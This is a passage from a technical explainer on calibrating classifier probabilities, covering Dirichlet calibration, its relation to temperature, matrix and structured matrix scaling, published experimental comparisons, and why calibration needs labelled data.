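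Now take all the inputs whose true class is j, and suppose that the network's output vectors for them follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α⁽ʲ⁾ = (α_j1, …, α_jk) and density f_j. Each class has its own parameters. Let π_j be the share of all inputs that belong to class j. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class j for an input that received the vector q:

$$P(Y = j \mid \hat p(X) = q) = \frac{\pi_j f_j(q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i f_i(q)}$$

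These probabilities make up the ideal calibration map. Taking the logarithm of the numerator turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\big(\pi_j f_j(q)\big) = \underbrace{\ln \pi_j - \ln B(\alpha^{(j)})}_{b_j} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \underbrace{(\alpha_{ji} - 1)}_{w_{ji}} \ln q_i$$

The result is linear in the logarithms of the reported probabilities. To recover the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, we exponentiate these k sums and divide each exponential by their total, which is what the softmax does. So the ideal map is softmax(W ln q + b), where row j of W holds the Dirichlet parameters of class j, each minus 1, and b_j is the logarithm of the class's frequency minus the logarithm of its Dirichlet normaliser.

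Suppose that cats, dogs and foxes are equally common and that a network's output vectors for them follow Dirichlet distributions with parameters (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), respectively. Subtracting 1 from each parameter gives W = I, the identity matrix. The three intercepts are equal, so they cancel in the softmax. The map returns every vector unchanged, which means the network is already calibrated.

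If the parameters are (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3) instead, W is 2I. The map squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). This network is underconfident, and the correction is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.5.

### Do the outputs have to follow Dirichlet distributions?

The network's outputs don't have to follow Dirichlet distributions, because a developer fits W and b directly to the validation labels without estimating the distributions. Kull and colleagues compare this with Platt scaling, which can be derived from normally distributed scores but is used on scores of all kinds.

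The Dirichlet assumption matters little because any function of q that multiplies all the densities f_j cancels in Bayes' rule. The map has the right form whenever, for every pair of classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is a linear function of ln q plus a constant. Dirichlet distributions satisfy this condition, and so do many others. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues make the same point about all corrections that apply a softmax to a linear function.

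When the condition fails, the ideal map lies outside the family, though fitting still finds a good map within it. With two classes, for example, no map in the family can raise probabilities near 0.1 and 0.6 while lowering those near 0.3 and 0.9. Some miscalibration remains no matter how many labels the developer has.

### What the intercept and the matrix can change

The intercept multiplies the probability of each class by a fixed factor. Take W = I and b = (0, ln 3, 0). Adding ln 3 to the logarithm of the dog probability multiplies that probability by 3, and the softmax then divides by the new sum:

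$$(0.6,\; 0.3,\; 0.1) \;\to\; \frac{(0.6,\; 0.9,\; 0.1)}{1.6} = (0.375,\; 0.5625,\; 0.0625)$$

Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class, for example from "cat" to "dog", so it can raise or lower a classifier's accuracy, which temperature scaling never changes.

The diagonal entries of W act as exponents, so they give each class something like its own temperature. This is enough to correct the predictions for the 200 photographs from the first section, which no single temperature could improve. Exponents of 0.807 for cat, 1.322 for dog and 1 for fox, together with b = (0.056, −0.018, 0), turn (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Those are the true class frequencies, so the calibration error disappears. (It is an easy case, since the map has 12 adjustable numbers and only two vectors to match.)

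The off-diagonal entries let the reported probability of one class affect the corrected probability of another, which can help when a classifier keeps confusing the same two classes. Kull and colleagues show an example with AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on a dataset that grades cars as unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good. For cars whose true grade was "acceptable", AdaBoost on average gave "unacceptable" a higher probability than "acceptable". It still did after temperature scaling and after isotonic regression, which corrects each class separately. After Dirichlet calibration, "acceptable" had the highest average probability.

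### Three ways to write the same map

Kull and colleagues write the family in three forms and prove that all three contain exactly the same maps. The generative form uses the Dirichlet parameters α and the class frequencies π, as in the derivation above. The linear form uses W and b, and it is the convenient one for fitting because its parameters can take any values. The canonical form uses a matrix A and a probability vector c:

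$$\hat\mu(q) = \text{softmax}\big(A \ln(kq) + \ln c\big)$$

Here no entry of A is negative, and every column of A contains at least one 0.

Only the canonical form gives each map a unique set of parameters. In the linear form, adding the same number to every entry in a column of W doesn't change the output. For example, adding 1 to every entry in column i changes every class's score by ln q_i, and this shared change cancels in the softmax. Adding a constant to every entry of b has no effect on the output either.

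The generative form is ambiguous for the same reason. With equally common classes, Dirichlet parameters of (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3) give the identity map, just as (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) did. The two networks' outputs have different distributions, but both networks are calibrated.

The canonical form removes this freedom by fixing the smallest entry of each column at 0 and making c sum to 1. To convert a fitted W and b, one subtracts from each column of W its smallest entry and computes c as the map's output for the uniform vector u = (1/k, …, 1/k):

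$$a_{ji} = w_{ji} - \min_{l} w_{li}, \qquad c = \text{softmax}(W \ln u + b)$$

For three classes, the linear form has 12 parameters, but only 8 are independent once we remove these redundancies. With k classes, it has k² − 1 independent parameters.

The conversion also shows that every fitted map meets the third requirement. A fitted W can contain entries below −1, which would correspond to negative Dirichlet parameters, but Dirichlet parameters must be positive. After the conversion, all entries of A are at least 0, so adding 1 gives valid parameters. Every map in the family is therefore the ideal one for some set of Dirichlet distributions and class frequencies.

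### Reading a fitted map

The vector c is the corrected output for an input on which the network gives every class the same probability. The columns of A describe what happens when the network nearly rules out one class. Suppose it gives class i a tiny probability ε and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The corrected probability of class j is then roughly proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{a_{ji}}$$

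so a class with an entry of 0 in column i keeps its probability, and a class with a large entry loses nearly all of it. In the identity map, column i has a 1 in row i and 0 everywhere else, so only class i becomes improbable.

Kull and colleagues fitted a map to a small neural network on a three-class abalone dataset. The third column of the map's matrix is (0.50, 0.00, 0.94). If the network gives class 3 a probability of 0.0001 and splits the rest evenly between classes 1 and 2, the map corrects the probabilities to about 0.01 for class 1 and 0.99 for class 2. On this dataset, a near-zero probability for class 3 is also strong evidence against class 1, but the network's own output doesn't reflect that.

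The score of class j includes the term a_ji ln(kq_i), in which the logarithm is positive if q_i is above an equal share, 1/k, and negative if it is below. A large entry in row j and column i therefore raises the probability of class j when the network gives class i more than an equal share, and lowers it when the network gives class i less.

Their larger example is a convolutional network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with one class for each digit from 0 to 9. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1.35 and 2.16, so the map mostly sharpens the probabilities, much as a temperature of about 0.5 would. Most of the off-diagonal entries are below 0.3. The largest is 0.63, in the row for digit 2 and the column for digit 8, and it raises the probability of a 2 whenever the network strongly suspects an 8. If the network gives 8 a probability of 0.5, for instance, this entry multiplies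 the odds of 2 against 0 by

$$(10 \times 0.5)^{0.63} \approx 2.8$$

because the entry for digit 0 in the same column is 0.

After the correction, the network mistook 26 fewer 2s for 8s and classified 50 more 2s correctly. It also mistook 24 fewer 6s for 0s, but 18 more 0s for 6s. Over all ten digits, it made 101 more correct predictions, and its error rate fell from 3.83% to 3.35%.

Interpreting single entries this way requires care because all the entries act at once. Kull and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a map does from A and c without doing the computation, and a conference reviewer of their paper found the interpretations "rather difficult and not clearly beneficial". Comparing the network's mistakes before and after a correction, as the SVHN example does, is probably a safer way to find out which classes the correction affects.

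### How it relates to other corrections

Temperature scaling is the special case of Dirichlet calibration with W = I/T and b = 0. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum. Kull and colleagues found that the fitted Dirichlet map was very close to a temperature scaling map for many deep networks. They leave open which architectures and training methods produce networks for which temperature scaling is enough.

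With two classes, Dirichlet calibration is the same as beta calibration, a method that Kull, Silva Filho and Flach had published in 2017. The Dirichlet distribution with two classes is the beta distribution, and the map for the probability q of the first class has three parameters:

$$\hat\mu(q) = \sigma\big(r \ln q - s \ln(1 - q) + m\big)$$

In terms of the linear form, r = w₁₁ − w₂₁, s = w₂₂ − w₁₂ and m = b₁ − b₂. If r = s, the method is equivalent to Platt scaling applied to the logit of q, and if m is also 0, it is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/r. Separate values of r and s allow different corrections for probabilities near 0 and near 1. With r = 1, s = 2 and m = 0, a probability of 0.9 rises to 0.989, and 0.1 rises only to 0.110.

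Silva Filho and colleagues also point out that a logistic curve that takes the probability itself, rather than its logit, as input cannot reproduce the identity map, so it makes an already calibrated classifier worse. Beta calibration can avoid this because it reduces to the identity when r = s = 1 and m = 0.

Matrix scaling has the same form as Dirichlet calibration but takes the logits z as input instead of the log-probabilities ln q. Mattei and Loureiro describe it as training a logistic regression model on top of the network's logits. Kull and colleagues arrange the methods by input and number of classes:

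| Input | Two classes | More than two classes | Distributions used in the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Platt scaling | Matrix scaling | Normal |
| Log-probabilities | Beta calibration | Dirichlet calibration | Beta, Dirichlet |

The same W can have very different effects on logits and log-probabilities. In the previous section, doubling the dog logit changed (3, 2, 0) to (3, 4, 0), which raised the probability of "dog" from 0.26 to 0.72. Doubling the logarithm of the dog probability instead lowers the probability to 0.08, because the logarithm is negative. The log-probabilities are the logits minus a number that is the same for every class, so the two methods agree for a given W and b if all the rows of W have the same sum, as they do in temperature scaling. Vector scaling, which uses a diagonal W, generally gives different results on logits and log-probabilities.

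Using probabilities instead of logits loses some information. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities, so Dirichlet calibration has to treat them alike. Matrix scaling can treat them differently, which helps if the overall level of the logits is related to how often the network is right. Computers also round extreme probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, which removes differences between very confident predictions.

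Using log-probabilities instead of logits seems to worsen results only slightly in practice. Kull and colleagues found that matrix scaling usually had a slightly lower log-loss than Dirichlet calibration with the same penalty, but the difference was below 1% on average. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues applied temperature, vector and matrix scaling to both logits and log-probabilities on image datasets, and log-probabilities were never significantly worse. In return, Dirichlet calibration works with any classifier that reports probabilities, including decision trees, which have no logits, and commercial systems that don't reveal theirs.

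### Fitting the map

Fitting a Dirichlet map amounts to training a logistic regression model with k inputs, the log-probabilities, and k classes. The procedure is:

1. Run the frozen network on the validation set and store its probability vectors with the correct labels.
2. Replace any probability of exactly 0 by a tiny positive number, and take logarithms.
3. Find the W and b that minimise the log-loss plus a penalty on large parameters.
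4. Repeat the third step with different penalty strengths, and choose between them by cross-validation.

The log-loss is convex in W and b, as it is in 1/T for temperature scaling. Developers can fit W and b with standard logistic regression software, or add the map to the network as an extra layer and train only that layer.

The penalty is needed because a full matrix has enough parameters to overfit the validation set. Ordinary L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Kull and colleagues found this sufficient for many classifiers other than deep networks. But it shrinks the diagonal of W towards 0, and at W = 0 the corrected probabilities don't depend on the network's output.

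For deep networks they proposed off-diagonal and intercept regularisation, or ODIR, which leaves the diagonal alone:

$$L = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \hat\mu\big(\hat p(x_i)\big)_{y_i}}_{\text{log-loss}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}^2}_{\text{off-diagonal entries}} + \nu\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j^2}_{\text{intercepts}}$$

The first term is the log-loss on the n validation examples. The second is the average squared off-diagonal entry of W, which discourages one class's probability from affecting another's unless this lowers the log-loss enough to outweigh the penalty. The third is the average squared intercept. The intercepts have their own penalty strength ν because they are added to the scores, whereas the entries of W multiply the log-probabilities, so the two are on different scales. The diagonal entries of W are not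 penalised, so they can adjust freely to the bias of each class.

As λ grows, the off-diagonal entries shrink to 0 and the map becomes vector scaling on log-probabilities. If ν grows as well, the intercepts also shrink to 0, leaving one exponent per class. These exponents can still differ between classes, so even very strong ODIR does not reduce the map to temperature scaling.

Kull and colleagues chose λ and ν by five-fold cross-validation within the validation set. For each pair of values, they fitted the map on four fifths of the examples, computed the log-loss on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. They selected the pair with the lowest average log-loss, kept all five maps fitted with that pair, and averaged their predictions.

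Two reviewers of Kull and colleagues' paper asked whether the full matrix contributes anything, since a strong enough penalty on its off-diagonal entries reduces the method to vector scaling. Kull and colleagues tested this for matrix scaling with ODIR on 14 image networks by setting the fitted off-diagonal entries to 0. For 6 networks, the log-loss changed by less than 0.0001, so the penalty had already made these entries negligible. For the other 8, the log-loss got worse.

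That test alone slightly understates how well a diagonal map can perform, because the diagonal entries were fitted together with the rest. Comparing matrix scaling with vector scaling, which fits its diagonal separately, avoids this problem. Matrix scaling had lower log-loss than vector scaling on all 8 networks, by 0.001 to 0.03, and in 13 of 14 repetitions with new splits of the data. Effects between pairs of classes are therefore real in some networks, but correcting them improves log-loss only slightly.

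How zero probabilities are handled can affect the result. Kull and colleagues replace a 0 with 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, whose logarithm is about −708. An off-diagonal entry of 0.01 then lowers another class's score by 7, which divides its odds by more than 1,000. Berta and colleagues cut the logarithms off at about −90, so the same entry lowers the score by only 0.9.

Berta and colleagues also call the ODIR penalty "ad hoc" and point out that its effect depends on how confident the network is. When the log-probabilities are close together, W needs larger changes to produce the same correction, so a given λ restricts the map more. Their version, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling to bring all networks to a common scale. It then penalises departures from the identity matrix, including on the diagonal, and weakens the penalty as the number of validation examples grows. With few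 examples, the result stays close to plain temperature scaling, whereas ODIR still fits a separate exponent for every class.

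## Which method works better when the new data resemble the validation data?

On deep image classifiers, a well-regularised matrix usually does slightly better than a single temperature, but a badly regularised matrix does much worse than the temperature. On other kinds of classifier, the matrix can win by more. The validation and test data come from the same source in all the experiments in this section, but the published results still disagree, largely because the researchers tested different classifiers, ranked the methods by different measures and fitted them with unequal care.

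### One temperature against a full matrix

Guo and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers and 4 text classifiers. For each one they fitted six corrections on a validation set and measured the ECE on the test set with 15 bins. Besides temperature, vector and matrix scaling, they tried three methods that sort predictions into bins and replace each bin's probability with the frequency observed there. The simplest of these is histogram binning. Some of their results, as ECE in per cent:

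| Dataset (classes) | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | ResNet 110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 |
| Stanford Cars (196) | ResNet 50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
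| Reuters news (8) | 3-layer averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Film reviews (5) | TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 |

Matrix scaling did badly when there were many classes. On CIFAR-100, it fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 validation photographs. It worsened the ResNet's calibration and raised its error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters, its log-loss for the ResNet was slightly lower than that of temperature scaling (0.205 versus 0.210).

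In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image classifiers, so their claim that it outperformed all the other methods on the image tasks is overstated. It did not have the lowest ECE for any of the 4 text classifiers. On the Reuters articles, it made the ECE slightly worse, and only vector scaling improved it. The Reuters network was already well calibrated, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the choice of bins or the data split may have affected the result.

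The binning methods did best in some of the other comparisons, but a method can lower ECE while making the network much less accurate. Histogram binning reduced the ECE of the ImageNet network from 5.48% to 4.36% but raised its error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

The main evidence for the claim that miscalibration is "low dimensional" is the comparison with vector scaling, which had the higher ECE in 15 of the 19 comparisons. The results are much more even by log-loss, which both methods minimise: vector scaling was better in 10 comparisons, temperature scaling in 8, and they tied in one. The failure of matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 doesn't show that miscalibration is low dimensional either, because a matrix that overfits will do badly whether or not the classes need different corrections.

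Guo and colleagues wrote that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small validation set, even with regularisation. Kull and colleagues disagreed, and their experiments with ODIR were partly a test of that claim.

### Dirichlet calibration on 231 small problems

Kull and colleagues' larger experiment used 21 public datasets, mostly tables of measurements, with 3 to 15 classes and 150 to 101,500 examples each. They trained 11 kinds of classifier on every dataset, only one of them a neural network. They then ranked six corrections and the uncorrected classifier on eight measures, including accuracy, log-loss, the Brier score, both kinds of ECE, and how often the classifier passed a statistical test of calibration.

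Dirichlet calibration with an L2 penalty was significantly better than every other method on accuracy, log-loss and the test for classwise calibration. On the other five measures, it was among the best methods, which did not differ significantly from one another. Its average rank for log-loss was 2.25, compared with 2.92 for beta calibration applied to each class separately, 4.61 for temperature scaling and 5.54 for no correction.

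The size of the advantage depends on the classifier. Naive Bayes treats all measurements as independent and is often badly overconfident. Its average log-loss rank was 1.1 with Dirichlet calibration and 5.5 with temperature scaling, compared with 2.2 and 2.9 for the neural network. Beta calibration did better than Dirichlet calibration on random forests, and isotonic regression did better on decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

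Temperature scaling probably did worse in this experiment than it should have. On a six-class dataset of satellite measurements, naive Bayes had a log-loss of 3.87 both before and after temperature scaling, while Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.36. But a very high temperature would have brought the log-loss close to ln 6, or about 1.79, so the best temperature should have done at least about that well. Several other datasets show the same pattern, which suggests that the search for the best temperature failed on them.

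In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues found a convergence problem in the code that Guo and colleagues published for temperature scaling. On tabular data, this code raised the log-loss by 0.028 on average, while a better implementation lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the problem.

### Dirichlet calibration on 14 deep networks

For their second experiment, Kull and colleagues used 14 image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The table compares temperature scaling with Dirichlet calibration under ODIR. Its average ranks are out of six because Kull and colleagues also ranked three other corrections and the uncorrected network.

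| Measure | Average rank, temperature scaling | Average rank, Dirichlet calibration | Networks where temperature scaling was better | Networks where Dirichlet calibration was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 3.50 | 2.93 | 7 | 7 |
| Brier score | 3.50 | 2.21 | 3 | 11 |
| Classwise ECE | 3.71 | 2.79 | 3 | 11 |
| Confidence ECE | 2.79 | 3.43 | 9 | 5 |

(The classwise ECEs published for CIFAR-100 go up to 0.47, although an average over 100 classes can't exceed 0.02. They must be sums over the classes, which doesn't affect the ranks.)

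Dirichlet calibration had the better average rank on three of these four measures, but Kull and colleagues report that its lead was not statistically significant. Dirichlet calibration, which can adjust each class separately, usually did better on the measure that covers every class, while temperature scaling usually did better on the measure that covers only the top answer.

The log-loss results also depend on the dataset. Dirichlet calibration was better on five of the six CIFAR-10 networks, and temperature scaling was better on five of the six CIFAR-100 networks, where Dirichlet calibration's matrix has far more parameters. Most of the differences were small (less than 0.02 on 12 of the 14 networks).

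The two exceptions were both LeNets, the oldest and least accurate design in the experiment. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's log-loss was 2.650 with temperature scaling and 2.490 with Dirichlet calibration, which also reduced its error rate from 66.4% to 62.5%. Dirichlet calibration can change which class a network predicts, so it has more room to improve a network that is wrong two thirds of the time.

The penalty mattered more than the choice of method. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration reduced the ECE from 18.5% to 14.5% with an ordinary L2 penalty and to 2.8% with ODIR, while temperature scaling reduced it to 2.4%. Matrix scaling with ODIR had a lower log-loss than temperature scaling on 11 of the 14 networks, including five of the six for CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about regularisation, although the improvements over temperature scaling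 were mostly small.

### Structured matrix scaling

Kull and colleagues had to tune their penalty separately for each network. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues looked for a penalty that works without tuning. They also extended the two-class calculation from the section on temperature scaling to give a theoretical reason for using a full matrix.

Suppose that the logits z of the inputs in class i follow a normal distribution with mean vector m_i, and that all classes share the covariance matrix Σ. Let π_i be the share of inputs in class i. By Bayes' rule, the score of class i is the logarithm of π_i times the density:

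$$\ln \pi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(z - m_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m_i) = \underbrace{m_i^\top \Sigma^{-1}}_{\text{row } i \text{ of } W} z + \underbrace{\ln \pi_i - \tfrac{1}{2} m_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} m_i}_{b_i} - \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$$

The normalising constant of the density and the last term are the same for every class, so they cancel in the softmax, leaving matrix scaling, softmax(Wz + b). Temperature scaling would be enough only if W were equivalent to a multiple of the identity matrix and all the intercepts were equal. Berta and colleagues, writing about the two-class case, see no reason why such conditions should hold in practice.

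If each class has its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms remain, as they do with two classes. For k classes, the ideal map then has k³ + k² + k parameters, which is more than a million for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues considered this too many to fit, so they did not go beyond the full matrix.

Their method first applies temperature scaling and then fits a matrix W = I + diag(v) + M to the result. The vector v adjusts each class's own factor, and M contains only off-diagonal entries. With n validation examples, the loss is

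$$L = \text{log-loss} + \frac{1}{n^{\tau}}\Big[\lambda_b\, k^{\rho}\, \|b\| + \lambda_v\, k^{\rho}\, \|v\| + \lambda_M\, \big(k(k-1)\big)^{\rho}\, \|M\|\Big]$$

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a group of parameters. Each group has its own penalty, which is stronger for larger groups. Berta and colleagues started from a baseline in which ρ, τ and all three λs are 1. With 5,000 examples, the factor in front of ‖M‖ is then 90/5,000 = 0.018 for 10 classes and 9,900/5,000 = 1.98 for 100 classes. The matrix therefore stays much closer to plain temperature scaling when there are 100 classes, unless the data strongly favour a different correction.

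Tests of the method covered 1,365 tabular problems, one for each combination of 7 kinds of classifier, 65 datasets and 3 ways of splitting each dataset. The table shows the average change after correction, where negative numbers are improvements. Structured vector scaling is the same method without M.

| Method | Change in log-loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
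| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Structured matrix scaling was the only method that ranked significantly better than all the others. However, Berta and colleagues had used 33 of the 65 datasets to search for good default penalties, which may have given their method a small advantage.

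The comparison is less fair to Dirichlet calibration. Kull and colleagues recommend choosing its penalties by cross-validation for each problem, but Berta and colleagues fixed them at 0.001, because fitting the method even once on all 1,365 problems was already very slow. We can see how much this matters on CIFAR-100, because Berta and colleagues reused the logits that Kull and colleagues had released. The table combines the changes in log-loss from both papers:

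| CIFAR-100 network | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration, tuned by Kull and colleagues | Dirichlet calibration, fixed by Berta and colleagues | Structured matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5 | −0.134 | −0.294 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| ResNet 110 | −0.602 | −0.598 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| ResNet 110, stochastic depth | −0.410 | −0.408 | +1.201 | −0.437 |
| DenseNet 40 | −0.961 | −0.958 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
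| Wide ResNet 32 | −0.858 | −0.849 | +0.540 | −0.869 |

With the fixed penalty, Dirichlet calibration made every network worse. With tuned penalties, it came within 0.01 of temperature scaling on four of the networks and gave the largest improvement of all on LeNet. Kull and colleagues' matrix scaling with tuned ODIR did about as well as structured matrix scaling on these five networks. For deep networks, then, the main advantage of structured matrix scaling is convenience. It needs no tuning, and in Berta and colleagues' tests it ran about 70 times faster than a single fit of Dirichlet calibration.

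### CalArena

The largest comparison so far is *CalArena*, in which Berta and colleagues tested dozens of corrections in 1,791 experiments, each a pairing of one dataset with one trained classifier. For the reasons given in the first section, they rank methods by how much the correction lowers a proper score, the Brier score, on the test set:

$$\Phi = \text{Brier score before correction} - \text{Brier score after correction}$$

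For the 200 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, the ideal calibration map has Φ = 0.02, while a correction that replaces every prediction with the overall class frequencies has Φ = −0.025. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to the log-loss because the log-loss can be infinite.

A method's winrate combines its results from many datasets. It is the share of competing methods that the method beats in an experiment, averaged over all experiments. If four methods improve the Brier score by 0.010, 0.009, 0.002 and −0.001, their winrates in that experiment are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The uncorrected classifier also counts as a competitor. A winrate is easy to interpret, but a win by 0.0001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

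Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate across the three main multiclass benchmarks, followed by structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling. Its win rate was almost 0.95 on 20 image experiments and nearly 0.7 on 520 experiments with classical tabular classifiers. On 84 experiments with newer tabular models, mostly with few classes, it did about as well as vector scaling and a method that fits a smooth curve to each class.

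Dirichlet calibration and plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. *CalArena* applies every method to log-probabilities, so Dirichlet calibration, matrix scaling and structured matrix scaling all fit maps of the form softmax(W ln q + b), with the same number of parameters. They differ only in the penalty and the fitting procedure, so the form of the map can't explain the small improvement. With two classes, Dirichlet calibration reduces to beta calibration, which has only three free parameters, and it was among the three best methods on average.

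On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a matrix would need about a million parameters, and Berta and colleagues ran none of the full-matrix methods. Ensemble temperature scaling had the highest winrate, almost 1. It averages the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and the uniform distribution, with weights fitted on the validation set, so it needs only three free parameters. No method consistently improved the classical tabular classifiers with two classes. The best winrate was around 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected classifiers.

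Several limits affect how much these rankings can tell us about Dirichlet calibration and temperature scaling:

- Every method ran with fixed hyperparameters, which on CIFAR-100 was enough to turn Dirichlet calibration from a competitive method into a harmful one.
- Only 41 of the 1,791 experiments involve images, and none involve language models.
- The Brier score covers the whole probability vector, so the ranking could change for a user who needs only the top answer's confidence.
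- The same four researchers developed structured matrix scaling and the benchmark, and the classical tabular part draws on the repository they had used to choose its default penalties. They used no image data for that choice, though, and the method's lead was largest on images.

### Is one parameter enough?

The two most recent recommendations conflict. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, while Berta and colleagues conclude in *CalArena* that flexible maps do better when their regularisation suits the problem.

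Mattei and Loureiro want a correction that never changes the predicted class. They argue from a proof and don't measure how well the alternatives perform. Berta and colleagues instead want the best proper score for the whole probability vector. They let a correction change predictions, and the score reflects any harm this does to the probabilities.

In Kull and colleagues' experiment, Dirichlet calibration with ODIR lowered the error rate of 12 of the 14 deep networks and raised it by at most 0.1 percentage points on the other two. A flexible correction can make a network much less accurate if its matrix is badly regularised, as with the one that raised the ResNet's error rate to 38.8%, but the risk seems small if the matrix is well regularised. Results for the most accurate of the 14 networks, a 152-layer ResNet for SVHN, give Mattei and Loureiro's advice some support. Dirichlet calibration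 lowered its error rate from 1.85% to 1.81%, but temperature scaling gave the lower log-loss, 0.079 against 0.080.

Whether one parameter is enough also depends on how much improvement matters. On the eight ResNets and DenseNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that Berta and colleagues tested in *Structured Matrix Scaling*, temperature scaling reduced log-loss by 94% to 99% as much as structured matrix scaling did. For these networks, Guo and colleagues are close to right that miscalibration is low-dimensional, and a winrate of 0.95 for the more flexible method is compatible with this. On the two LeNets, however, temperature scaling reduced log-loss by only 29% and 49% as much. On the tabular problems, it reduced log-loss by about 70% as much and the Brier score by about half as much.

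A developer who can't let the answers change can still use Dirichlet calibration by keeping the network's own answer and reporting the corrected probability of that class. In an example from the previous section, the correction turned (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625). The system would still answer "cat", but with a confidence of 0.375, and a user who saw the whole vector would see a higher probability for "dog".

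## Why can neither method be fitted without labels?

Both methods choose their parameters by minimising the log-loss, which depends on the probability given to the correct class. Without a label, there is no way to know which of the k probabilities that is. For temperature scaling, we can separate what the labels contribute from what the network's outputs contribute. With β = 1/T, the log-loss on n examples is

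$$L(\beta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\beta z^{(i)}_j}}_{\text{outputs only}} \;-\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z^{(i)}_{y_i}}_{\text{needs labels}}$$

In temperature scaling, the labels affect the loss only through the average logit of the true class. The rest of the loss can be computed from unlabelled photographs. In Dirichlet calibration, the labels affect the loss through k² + k numbers: the share of examples in each class and, for each class, the sum of its examples' log-probability vectors. The target of the fit also depends on labels, because the ideal calibration map takes each output to the class frequencies among the inputs that receive it.

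The network's own output can't replace the labels. If we treat its predictions as correct, it makes no errors, and the fitted temperature goes to 0. If we draw labels at random from its probabilities, the best temperature is on average 1, because log-loss is a proper scoring rule. Neither result depends on how good the network is.

### Three deployments with identical outputs

Suppose three hospitals use the same two-class network, and that in each of them every prediction has a logit gap of 4, which means a confidence of 0.982. The hospitals differ only in how often the network is right:

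| Accuracy | Best temperature | Log-loss before correction | Log-loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.885 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 1.359 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 0.870 | 0.058 | 0.056 |

The network is overconfident in the first two hospitals and slightly underconfident in the third, but its outputs are the same in all three. A procedure that uses only those outputs must therefore return the same temperature for each hospital, however many unlabelled cases it is given. A wrong temperature can also be worse than no correction. Using 0.870 would raise the first hospital's log-loss from 0.818 to 0.929, and using 2.885 would raise the third's from 0.058 to 0.237.

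A procedure could also compare the new inputs with older data that do have labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this isn't enough either. Even someone who knew the full distribution of the old inputs and labels, and the full distribution of the new inputs, could not in general work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data. Doing so requires an assumption that determines how the new labels depend on the new inputs. The result also applies to calibration. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a method that could calibrate any classifier without labels would also reveal its accuracy.

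Two reasonable assumptions can lead to different corrections. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common in the old data, and that 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs have pointed ears. The network's only input is whether an animal's ears are pointed. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.75 when they are and "dog" a probability of 0.875 when they are not, and both probabilities are correct. In the new data, the share of animals with pointed ears has risen from 60% to 75%.

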